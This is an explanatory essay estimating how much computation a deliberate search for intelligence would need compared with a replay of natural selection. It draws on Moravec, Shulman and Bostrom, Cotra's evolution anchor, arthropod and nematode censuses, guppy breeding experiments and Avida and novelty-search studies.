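# How much cheaper than natural selection could a deliberate search for intelligence be?

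## Why does the evolutionary argument for AI depend on the cost of the search?

An evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI) holds that because natural selection produced human intelligence, engineers can produce a machine of comparable ability. Versions of it have circulated since the 1970s. In some, evolution is evidence that the problem is not very hard. In others, evolution is a procedure that a fast enough computer could repeat, so whether the argument works depends on how much computation the repetition would take. A faithful repetition would take far more than anyone can buy. But natural selection was not aiming to produce intelligence, and a search set up for that purpose could skip much of what happened in nature. Nobody knows how much, and the guesses differ by many factors of ten.

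### The argument in Moravec and Chalmers

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his version of the argument on evidence from animals. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) observed that vertebrates and molluscs both include intelligent species, although their common ancestor resembled a hydra and had only a primitive nerve net. An octopus in a Jacques Cousteau film pulls the cork out of a sunken fishbowl to reach the lobster inside. Birds do well on learning tests using forebrain regions that mammals lack. Moravec reasoned that if intelligence arose several times, building it may be easier than people assume. He compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before aircraft existed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) generalized the comparison, writing that designing the equal of something that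 evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task".

That rule leaves the amount of effort open. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* notes that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, and that engineers might have had to work the same way, crashing one population of flying machines after another. It replies that, historically, they did not. This is encouraging, but one case in which designers needed less search than evolution does not show how much less they would need for intelligence. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calculated that the memory of large computers grew about as much per decade as the largest nervous systems had grown per hundred million years, a ratio of ten million. This ratio compares growth in size, with bits standing in for neurons. It does not count the designs that nature tried and discarded,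 so it does not estimate how much effort the search took.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI within centuries. People have some foresight and evolution had none, so people should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers also listed ways to resist the conclusion, such as arguing that evolution needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

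Arkady Plotnitsky, a commentator from cultural studies, pressed the point about complexity. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that nobody has to emulate the whole history of evolution, since any process that resembles it in producing an intelligent system will do. He would be surprised if intelligence depended on complexity that people could not replicate within centuries, but he had no proof, which is partly why he made the evolutionary argument secondary to the case for emulating a human brain. His answer leaves open how much computation such a process would need. It might be a trillionth of what evolution used or nearly all of it.

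### The two forms

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom separated two arguments that earlier writers had tended to treat as one. They called them the argument from problem difficulty and the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

| Step | Problem difficulty | Evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same. |
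| 2 | If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | The same. |
| 3 | If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed on the way to humans. |
| 4 | If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. | (No further premise.) |
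| Conclusion | Engineers will before long build human-level machine intelligence. | Genetic algorithms will before long match some of evolution's results, human-level intelligence included. |

In a "non-hard" world, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. The existence of humans does not settle whether our world is non-hard, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where intelligence arose. Both arguments assume that it is, so this premise does not determine which of them requires a numerical estimate.

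The two arguments differ in step 3. In the argument from problem difficulty, that step relates two difficulties without measuring either, so a reader can accept it without any calculation, out of general confidence that researchers find clever methods. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this confidence needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that too much of it makes evolution irrelevant, because if researchers can be expected to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search, it hardly matters whether intelligence was one of them. Since neither difficulty is measured, the conclusion is also imprecise, and the premises give no way to put a date on "before too long."

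Step 3 of the argument from evolutionary algorithms compares the computation that the search requires with the computation that people will have, so judging it requires at least a rough estimate of each. With both estimates, the argument could yield a date, which the argument from problem difficulty cannot do. Shulman and Bostrom write that without these estimates, one has to rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty and its more intuitive premises.

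### Natural selection as a search

A search generates candidates, tests them and keeps the better ones. Moravec described biological evolution and human technology in almost these terms, as the same process in two media. In nature, the candidates are organisms, and the fitness function, the rule that scores them, amounts to how many descendants each one leaves. A genetic algorithm is a computer search that imitates this procedure, except that a programmer writes the fitness function.

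Suppose each candidate is a string of eight binary digits and the fitness function counts the ones. The program begins with four random strings: 11010010 scores 4, 00110111 scores 5, and 10000100 and 01001000 score 2 each. It discards the two weakest (selection). It joins the first half of 11010010 to the second half of 00110111 to get 11010111, which scores 6 (recombination). It then flips one digit at random, by luck the third, to get 11110111, which scores 7 (mutation). Most other flips would have lowered the score, and the program would have discarded the result in the next round. The program uses no information about good strings except their scores.

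How far a step-by-step search beats guesswork depends on the fitness function. There are 2^20, or about a million, strings of twenty binary digits, so a program that tried them in random order would need about half a million tests on average to find the string of twenty ones. If fitness is the number of ones, a program that starts with ten ones, flips one random digit at a time and keeps only improvements needs on average 20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1 tests, or about 59. If the fitness function instead gives full marks to the perfect string and zero to all the rest, the step-by-step program can't detect partial progress and does no better than guessing. Step 2 of both arguments amounts to a claim that intelligence resembles the easy case, in which partial progress raises the score.

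Moravec pointed out that designing in stages also reduces the number of tests. The number of trials needed to find the best assembly of components all at once grows exponentially with the number of components. If the twenty digits fall into four groups of five, and each group can be tested separately, trying every possibility within each group takes at most 4 × 32 = 128 tests. Real designs also need some overall planning, and the result is usually less efficient than the true optimum. According to Moravec, evolution also worked in stages, building cells from proteins, organs from cells and animals from organs, so not all of the saving is an advantage for designers over evolution.

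### Outer and inner search

The strings in the example do nothing once the program has made them, but animals learn. Learning is itself a search, in which a brain tries out behaviour and adjusts to the results. The evolution of intelligence therefore involves two searches, one inside the other. The outer search changes the inherited design over generations, while the inner search is the learning that each candidate does during its lifetime.

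In humans, the inner search, learning, seems to contribute a great deal. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, noted that an insect's genome of a few hundred million bits is enough to specify the connections of a hundred thousand neurons one by one, while the human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. He inferred that the human brain starts out as largely regular structure, which learning then shapes. The comparison rules out a human genome that lists every connection, but it does not show what share of the final wiring comes from learning, since a compact genetic rule can generate a large pattern.

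The nesting affects how much computation the search needs, because the outer search cannot score a design until the inner search has run. To test whether a mutated genome makes a more intelligent animal, a program first has to grow the brain and let it learn. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and that for intelligence it would plausibly have to include brain development, learning and cognition. In nature, the inner search is repeated for every animal that is born, whereas, as Moravec pointed out, engineers can copy what one robot has learned into another. Machine learning, which Chalmers lists as a route to AI separate from artificial evolution, can be seen as dividing the two searches between people and computers. Human designers do most of the outer search by choosing the initial system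 and its learning rule, and the computer does the inner search.

### Counting the cost

A single formula covers all of these cases:

**cost = (number of candidates × test time per candidate × operations per second) + cost of the environment**

The computation in a search is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary piece of arithmetic on a computer. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and multiplying that speed by the running time gives the total FLOP. A million candidates that each run for 1,000 seconds at 10^9 FLOP per second use 10^18 FLOP. If simulating their surroundings takes another 10^17 FLOP, the whole search takes 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

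The natural baseline is a plain replay, which simulates the nervous systems that lived during evolution without trying to make the search more efficient. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation for such a replay by multiplying the number of neurons alive at any moment by the length of evolutionary time and by the computation needed to simulate one neuron. They did not count candidates individually, and they left out bodies and surroundings. The efficiency gain is the computation needed for a plain replay divided by the computation needed for a designed search that reaches the same result.

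A designer can try to reduce any term. The number of candidates falls if the search avoids mutations that have reliably proved lethal, or skips stretches of evolution that had little to do with brains. The unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) suggests that those stretches were long, with most of evolution's time spent at the lower levels, perhaps before sex existed. Test time falls if a short examination can replace a whole life, and Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a program could assess an organism's competence in far fewer operations than the organism's brain performs over a natural lifespan. A simpler neuron model lowers the operations per second.

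Nature already had a physically realistic environment, but a computer search has to simulate one. Simulating it down to its microphysics would take so much computation that no reduction elsewhere could make the project feasible. Robots in the real world would avoid that computation, but they could not run faster than real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that important evolutionary developments might then take millions of years to repeat. They expect an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving to work better than a copy of nature. The formula adds the environment's computation to that of the candidates, so the total cannot fall below what the environment requires. In the numerical example, cutting the candidates' computation ten-thousandfold, from 10^18 to 10^14 FLOP, reduces the total only about elevenfold, because the environment still requires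 10^17 FLOP.

Gains from testing fewer candidates, testing each for less time and running them faster multiply if they are independent. A hundredfold cut in the number of candidates and a hundredfold cut in test time then give a gain of four orders of magnitude. But suppose that 90 of every 100 candidates are hopeless. Removing them before testing leaves 10 full tests, a tenfold gain. Stopping their tests after a hundredth of the usual time instead leaves the equivalent of 10.9 full tests, a gain of about ninefold. Using both methods yields only a tenfold gain, not the roughly ninetyfold gain that multiplying them would suggest, because both remove the same waste. Gains can also offset each other. If a test a hundred times shorter is so unreliable that the program has to repeat it ten times, only a tenfold gain remains.

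Shulman and Bostrom judged that the argument from evolutionary algorithms might need an efficiency gain of as much as thirty orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between the computing power needed for their most demanding replay of evolution and that of the fastest supercomputer of the time. They considered large gains almost certain but doubted that the gains would be large enough. They declined to estimate the size of the gain because they could find no good basis for doing so.

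## How much computation would a plain replay of evolution take?

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a plain replay would need a computer speed of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated a total of about 10^41 FLOP. (TAI is transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) These estimates can't be compared without conversion, because the first is a speed and the second is a total. The lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range also seems to contain an arithmetic error. Neither estimate includes simulating the organisms' surroundings or allows for the chance that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck.

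### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom began with insects, which dominate animal biomass on land. They assumed that 10^19 insects are alive at any moment and gave each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, a figure meant to err on the high side. A honeybee has almost 10^6 neurons and an ant about 250,000, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. This gives 10^24 insect neurons. They raised the total tenfold, to 10^25, to account for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (small crustaceans). Humans add at most a ten-millionth of the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each.

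The replay covers a billion years, somewhat longer than nervous systems have existed, and the computer has one year to finish it. It therefore has to run a billion times faster than life:

**speed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP per second for one neuron**

The last term depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. A multicompartment model divides the cell into many segments and calculates each one separately, which takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as the Hodgkin-Huxley model. A model that treats groups of neurons as units could take 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the very simple model. The totals in the last column use a year of about 3 × 10^7 seconds.

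| Neuron model | FLOP per second per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartment | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

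The top of the published range, 10^44 FLOP per second, agrees with this multiplication, but the bottom does not. The least demanding neuron model gives 10^34, a thousand times more than the published 10^31. To get down to 10^31, a neuron would have to use a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation every 17 minutes. Giving every insect a few thousand neurons instead of 10^5 would account for less than two of the three missing orders of magnitude. The most likely explanation seems to be a mistake, perhaps subtracting the three orders of magnitude for the least demanding model twice. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018) quoted the whole passage six years later in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, with the range unchanged.

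The correction helps their argument. They wrote that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not close the gap. At the rate they cite, one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century adds about 15 orders. That would take the fastest supercomputer of the time from 10^16 to almost exactly 10^31 FLOP per second, which is about their published minimum, so with that minimum the claim is barely true. With a minimum of 10^34, the machine would still be a thousand times too slow.

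### Cotra's estimate

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all nervous systems performed per second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first ones to when animals split off from other complex-celled life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10^16 seconds.

For the rate, she used nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms. She took their number to be between 10^20 and 10^22, a range she drew from a blog post, and settled on 10^21. The laboratory worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and she allowed each worm 10^4 FLOP per second, or slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. The rest is multiplication:

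**10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^25 FLOP per second**

**10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP**

This total is the evolution anchor. Cotra let worms stand for the whole animal kingdom because very small and very large nervous systems now contribute similar amounts of computation. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, close to the nematodes' 10^25. But people have been this numerous only very recently, whereas tiny animals have probably been about as common throughout. She called the worm-like animal the "average ancestor", although a count of 10^21 includes whole populations, with all the branches that never led to humans. She said that she had not investigated these inputs very thoroughly and expected that more research could easily improve them.

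### What separates the two totals

The number 10^25 appears in both calculations by coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom use it for the number of neurons, and Cotra uses it for the number of operations per second. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, each requiring about 33 FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom's version with simple neurons assumes 33 times as many neurons, 30 times as many FLOP per second per neuron and a period three times longer, so its total is about 3,000 times Cotra's.

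The choice of neuron model matters far more than any of them. It alone changes Shulman and Bostrom's total by ten orders of magnitude, and with the model that needs the least computation, their total is only three times Cotra's.

Estimates for the human brain help narrow the range. Cotra's central estimate is 10^15 FLOP per second, or around 10^4 per neuron. The most detailed multicompartment model would put the same brain at about 10^21, a million times higher, and the least demanding group model would put it at 10^11, ten thousand times lower. Her estimate is uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, neither end of the range is a good guide. A human neuron also plausibly needs more computation than a worm's because it has more synapses. The worm has about 25 per neuron, while a human brain, with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total, has at least a thousand per neuron. Insects presumably fall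 somewhere between, which suggests very roughly 30 to 10,000 FLOP per second per neuron.

### Checking the animal counts

Shulman and Bostrom took their figure of 10^19 insects from a 1952 publication. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) gives a much better-documented estimate for arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders, mites and crustaceans. The team collected about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and multiplied the average density in each type of habitat by the area it covers. They estimated that the soil contains about 10^19 arthropods, give or take a factor of two. Those living above ground add little to the total.

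The match with the older figure is misleading, because more than 95% of these animals are mites and springtails, which are not insects. That leaves at most 5 × 10^17 insects and other larger arthropods in the soil. At 10^5 neurons each, they have 5 × 10^22 in total. If mites and springtails have about 3,000 neurons each, as the smallest insects may, they add another 3 × 10^22. Land arthropods would then have around 10^23 neurons, a tenth of what Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

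Different counts of the same group of animals agree fairly well. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated 3 × 10^18 springtails, and *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails*, a separate global survey, gives 2 × 10^18. Rosenberg and colleagues also estimated that there are about 5 × 10^16 ants outside the trees, which is within the range of 1 to 6 × 10^16 from an earlier census based on leaf litter. With 250,000 neurons each, those ants have about 10^22 neurons. At the simple model's 1,000 FLOP per second per neuron, ants alone would perform as much computation as all the nematodes in Cotra's estimate, so her total may be too low even under its own assumptions.

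The extra order of magnitude for other animals looks reasonable. Marine arthropods, mostly crustaceans, have about ten times the biomass of land arthropods, although biomass is only a rough guide to the number of neurons.

Biomass provides a rough check on estimates of the nematode population. The springtail survey cites a global nematode biomass of about 31 million tonnes of carbon, or 31 billionths of a gram per worm if there are 10^21 worms. If carbon makes up about a seventh of a worm's fresh weight, as it does in the survey's figures for springtails, the average worm would be the size of a thread 0.6 mm long and 0.02 mm thick, which is plausible for a nematode. A population of 10^22 would require worms ten times lighter, which makes the top of Cotra's range less likely, at least for the soil.

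With the lower arthropod count, the world has about 10^24 neurons excluding those of nematodes, which add a few times 10^23. Over 10^16 seconds, at 30 to 10,000 FLOP per second per neuron, the replay would take between 3 × 10^41 and 10^44 FLOP. This estimate assumes that populations were as large as today's for hundreds of millions of years, though for much of that time there were no insects on land. No census can test that assumption, but past populations would have had to average a thousandth of today's to lower the total by three orders of magnitude.

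### Why the count starts with nervous systems

Life is several times older than the first neuron, and for most of its history it consisted of single cells. Shulman and Bostrom left out the period before neurons because engineers do not have to repeat it. Molecular evolution may account for much of the selection that has taken place on Earth, but computers run on electricity, so nobody has to rediscover the chemistry that powers a cell. If the insights that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant evolution began less than a billion years ago. The AI researcher Shane Legg had already given the same reason in 2008 for expecting a repetition to need less time and computation than the original.

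Eric Baum, a computer scientist, objected in 2004 that some of the useful evolution happened before the first neurons. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he argued that the way the genome is organised is itself valuable to an evolutionary search. That organisation determines what a random mutation does. If a genome listed every connection in a brain separately, one mutation would alter one connection, but in a genome of developmental rules, one mutation can enlarge a whole region and leave it working. A replay that begins with the first neurons starts with this encoding and doesn't have to evolve it.

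Some evidence suggests that the encoding matters. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, cites early work on evolving neural networks in which an indirect encoding, with rules that generate the network, solved harder problems much faster than a direct list of connections. Hannun argues that an earlier starting point requires fewer assumptions about what intelligence needs but more computation, much of which would simulate uninteresting behaviour. He plotted the complexity of the most advanced organism against time and found a bend about a billion years ago, when large multicellular organisms appeared. He suggests starting a simulation near there, which is close to where both replay estimates begin. The complexity values are his own judgement, so the bend is weak support for starting there. By a billion years ago, evolution had also produced several of the components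 that Baum had in mind, which a programmer would have to supply. As a compromise, Hannun prefers to supply rough versions and let the search improve them.

Finding those components by replay would take a great deal of computation. Going back 3.5 billion years adds less than one order of magnitude. The population adds far more, because the world has about 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single cells). Even at one FLOP per second per cell, simulating them for 10^17 seconds would take 5 × 10^47 FLOP, several million times the evolution anchor. Cotra acknowledged a version of this problem when she wrote that simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She did not correct for it, but gave it as one reason not to lower her estimate to reflect the ways researchers could improve on evolution.

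### Counting something other than neurons

Others have measured evolution in different units. Baum counted candidates, very roughly estimating that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, but did not count what each one computed. Matt Mahoney, whom Yampolskiy quotes, counted DNA copying. He assumed 10^31 cells with 10^6 base pairs (the letters of the genetic code) each, replicating about every 10^6 seconds, and reached 10^48 copy operations over three billion years. Including RNA and protein production raised his figure to about 10^50.

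Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, counted transcription, the step in which a cell copies DNA into RNA. They estimated that living things contain 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs and multiplied this by a copying speed of 30 bases per second, which gives about 10^39 operations per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that would be 10^55 operations. This is a very generous upper bound, because it assumes that cells transcribe all their DNA all the time and that a separate enzyme is working at every base, although each enzyme covers many bases at once. Animals hold less than 1% of the DNA, so almost none of this activity involves brains.

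The computation can also be estimated from energy. According to *Life's Energy and Information*, the physicist Gorshkov started from the energy that photosynthesis captures, assumed that life processes information as efficiently as physics allows, and obtained 10^35 bits per second. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) used the lower efficiency of the human brain or body and reported upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, just below Cotra's total of 10^41. The paper says it converted all the energy that Earth received from the Sun, but that method gives a much higher figure. Sunlight delivers about 1.7 × 10^17 joules per second. At the efficiency of a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, 10^16 seconds of sunlight would support nearly 10^47 FLOP. The closeness of the paper's figures to Cotra's total is therefore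 weak evidence for that total.

There is no agreed way to convert between copied DNA bases, bits and floating-point operations, so the apparent efficiency gain depends on the unit chosen. If a designed search reached human-level intelligence with 10^30 FLOP, it would use 11 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. The apparent gain would be 18 orders of magnitude when measured against Mahoney's 10^48 copy operations, counting each as one FLOP.

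## What is gained by selecting for intelligence itself?

Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, so it favors intelligence only when intelligence helps reproduction more than it hinders it. A designer can write a fitness function that rewards intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom list nature's indirect selection for intelligence among the inefficiencies that an engineer could avoid fairly easily. A breeding experiment with fish suggests that direct selection can change brain size thousands of times faster than nature did on average, at least for a few generations. It is much less certain that a search could sustain that speed, or that anyone could write a test that would guide it all the way to human-level intelligence.

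### Why nature selects weakly for intelligence

Brain tissue grows slowly and uses a lot of energy. According to *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations*, a study of a small tropical fish, a larger brain makes up for these disadvantages only if selection for cognitive ability is strong enough. An animal that grows a larger brain has less energy for other organs and may take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the disadvantages can therefore outweigh the benefits even where cleverer animals get more food.

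Short lives reduce the benefit further. Suppose a larger brain uses 5% of an animal's food throughout its life and, after a year of learning, brings in 10% more. Over a ten-year life, the extra food comes to 90% of a year's supply, and the brain uses 50%. Over a two-year life, both come to 10%. An animal that dies within the first year gains no extra food. Dangerous surroundings therefore weaken selection for learning, however useful learning would be to an animal that survived.

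Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence. Parasites evolve ways past their hosts' immune systems and the hosts evolve new defences, so selection can work on immunity for millions of years without giving either side a lasting advantage. A simulation can avoid this selection by leaving out parasites.

Weak selection also delays later improvements. If chance doesn't eliminate it early, a useful mutation takes roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N animals, where s is the advantage it gives. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 1% advantage needs about 2,800 generations, and one with a 0.01% advantage needs about 280,000. Any improvement that depends on that mutation has to wait until enough animals carry it.

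### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short equation:

**response = heritability × selection differential**

The selection differential is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population average, and the response is the amount by which their offspring exceed it. Heritability is the fraction of the parents' advantage that the offspring inherit.

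In a hypothetical species, brain size has a heritability of 0.5 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5%. Under weak natural selection, the animals that breed might have brains 0.01 standard deviations larger than average. If a breeder uses only the quarter with the largest brains, the parents' brains are 1.27 standard deviations larger than average.

| | Weak natural selection | Breeding from the top quarter |
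|---|---|---|
| Selection differential | 0.05% | 6.4% |
| Response per generation | 0.025% | 3.2% |
| Generations needed to triple brain size | 4,400 | 35 |

The breeder makes progress 127 times faster. The last row assumes that heritability and variation stay constant, which is unrealistic over such a large change.

A computer search can go further than a breeder can, because simulated animals don't have to find mates or resist disease. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, noted that reproduction can be taken for granted in such a search and tied directly to performance on an intelligence test.

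If survival depends equally on many independent traits, selecting for just one of them strengthens selection on it only by the square root of the number of traits. Suppose there are 100 such traits and a quarter of the animals survive. The survivors then exceed the average by about 0.13 standard deviations on each trait. Selecting the same fraction of animals on one trait alone would make that difference ten times larger. A thousandfold gain would require a million equally important traits. This limit does not apply if larger brains reduce survival, because natural selection then makes no progress towards them.

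Most of the available gain comes from choosing the right trait to select for, and harsher selection adds little. Breeding from only the best animal in every million, instead of the best quarter, raises the selection differential from 1.27 to about 5 standard deviations. That makes progress four times faster but requires 250,000 times as many candidates for each parent.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

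Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, tried direct selection on living animals. They started with three separate groups of 75 breeding pairs, descended from wild fish caught in Trinidad. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed first. They then scored each pair by brain weight relative to body size and bred the next generation from the offspring of the highest and lowest scorers. Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, report that the top and bottom 25% of pairs were selected, while *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports 20%.

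After two generations, large-brained females had brains 9.0% bigger, relative to body size, than small-brained females, and the difference among males was 7.7%. The large-brained fish also developed smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, which helps explain why natural selection had not already enlarged their brains. In a survival experiment with predators, large-brained females lived longer than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference to male survival.

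Van der Bijl and colleagues found a possible reason. They put a fishing lure painted like a predatory pike cichlid into the tanks. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is risky. The large-brained females made fewer and shorter inspections, perhaps because they needed less information to judge the danger. Brain size did not affect the males' inspections.

The trade-off between brain and gut size may not be universal. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the theory that other organs shrink as larger brains evolve, was wary of extending the result beyond guppies, since other species may make different trade-offs. A simulated animal has no gut to shrink and can have as many offspring as the program allows, but a larger simulated brain takes more FLOP to run.

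The guppies' brains changed far faster than human brains did. The 9% is the gap between lines selected for larger and smaller brains, so if both lines changed equally, each changed by a little over 2% per generation. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the two lineages separated about 6.5 million years ago. If their common ancestor had a chimpanzee-sized brain and a generation lasted 25 years, brain size in the human line grew by an average of about 0.0004% per generation. The guppies' rate was roughly 5,000 times higher. If a designed search could sustain that advantage with everything else unchanged, the efficiency gain would be nearly four orders of magnitude.

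But the guppy rate can't simply be extrapolated. At 2.2% per generation, a brain would triple in size in about 50 generations, and no experiment has come close to that. The response had already slowed by the fifth generation. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a 15.4% difference between the lines at that point, an average of about 3% per generation, compared with around 4% over the first two. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, which links the larger brains to the activity of one gene, attributes the rapid response to genetic variation already present in the founding fish. Once the useful variants have spread through a line, further growth depends on new mutations.

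The human rate is also an average over a very long period, which probably included many generations without growth and some in which brains shrank. With the heritability and variation from the worked example, steady growth at that rate would require a selection differential of only 0.0002 standard deviations. Such weak, constant selection seems less likely than occasional bursts of much stronger selection. Part of the 5,000-fold difference therefore comes from comparing the breeders' brief spurt with a long average, and would appear even if natural selection during its bursts was as strong as the breeders' selection.

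### Rewarding the steps along the way

Unlike a breeder, who starts with animals that already have brains of different sizes, someone searching for human-level intelligence has to start with candidates that have nothing resembling it. If the test is so hard that they all score zero, the search becomes guesswork. Shulman and Bostrom suggest using a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

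*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) measured how much such intermediate rewards can matter. It used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but do nothing else useful. A program ran faster if it evolved to perform any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. Harder functions earned larger speed increases, from twofold for the simplest to 32-fold for the hardest.

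The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a one wherever their digits match. The programs had just one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a zero only when both inputs are one. EQU requires at least five NAND operations, coordinated with instructions that read, move and output the data. The researchers varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
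|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more programs, averaging 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million where all nine functions earned a reward. With all nine rewards, there was one success for every 27 million programs tested, whereas the EQU-only populations had none in more than a billion. Allowing for chance, this implies that intermediate rewards made the search at least about 13 times more efficient. The true figure could be far higher, because a complete failure sets no upper limit.

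The experiment does not show that a designer would do better than natural selection, because natural selection also rewards intermediate steps. Simple nervous systems were useful to the animals that had them. A designer who rewarded only human-level intelligence would leave the intermediate steps unrewarded, as in the EQU-only experiment, and would do much worse than natural selection. To do better, the designer would have to reward improvements in intelligence that brought animals no immediate benefit.

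Those tests may not have to follow one exact sequence. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of withholding the reward from one or two of the simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once under each. The ancestor was only 16 mutations away from a program that could perform EQU, but the successful lineages took varied routes of between 51 and 721 mutational steps. Better mutations might shorten these routes. The team acknowledged that some readers might think they had made the experiment unfair by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones, but replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Both evolutionary arguments assume that such a path exists for intelligence, and Avida cannot confirm it.

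Some of the steps towards EQU lowered fitness. In one population, a mutation disabled NAND, one of the simplest rewarded functions, and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. They found the same dependence on a harmful mutation in three of the 23 successful populations. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded all three lineages just before they succeeded.

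### When aiming at the goal traps the search

A search can get stuck on a candidate that every small change makes worse, even though far better candidates exist elsewhere. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that rewarding progress towards a goal can cause this. The steps that lead to an ambitious goal may look nothing like it, so a fitness function that measures closeness to the goal will eliminate them. A programmer may be able to foresee the dead ends for a simple task, but writing a fitness function that avoids them gets harder as the goal gets more ambitious, and human-level intelligence is an extremely ambitious goal.

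Natural selection does not have intelligence as a goal. Lehman and Stanley cite a controversial view among biologists that complex life arose mainly as a by-product of random change, not because selection favoured complexity. On this view, strong selection can even hold complexity back by eliminating every departure from what currently works. If so, some of evolution's apparent waste was useful exploration, and a designer who removed it might slow the search.

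One experiment compared three ways of selecting simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze within a fixed time. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal. A small neural network steered each robot using six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. A second, called novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing far from where others had finished. A third assigned scores at random.

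| Maze | Reward for novelty | Reward for closeness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

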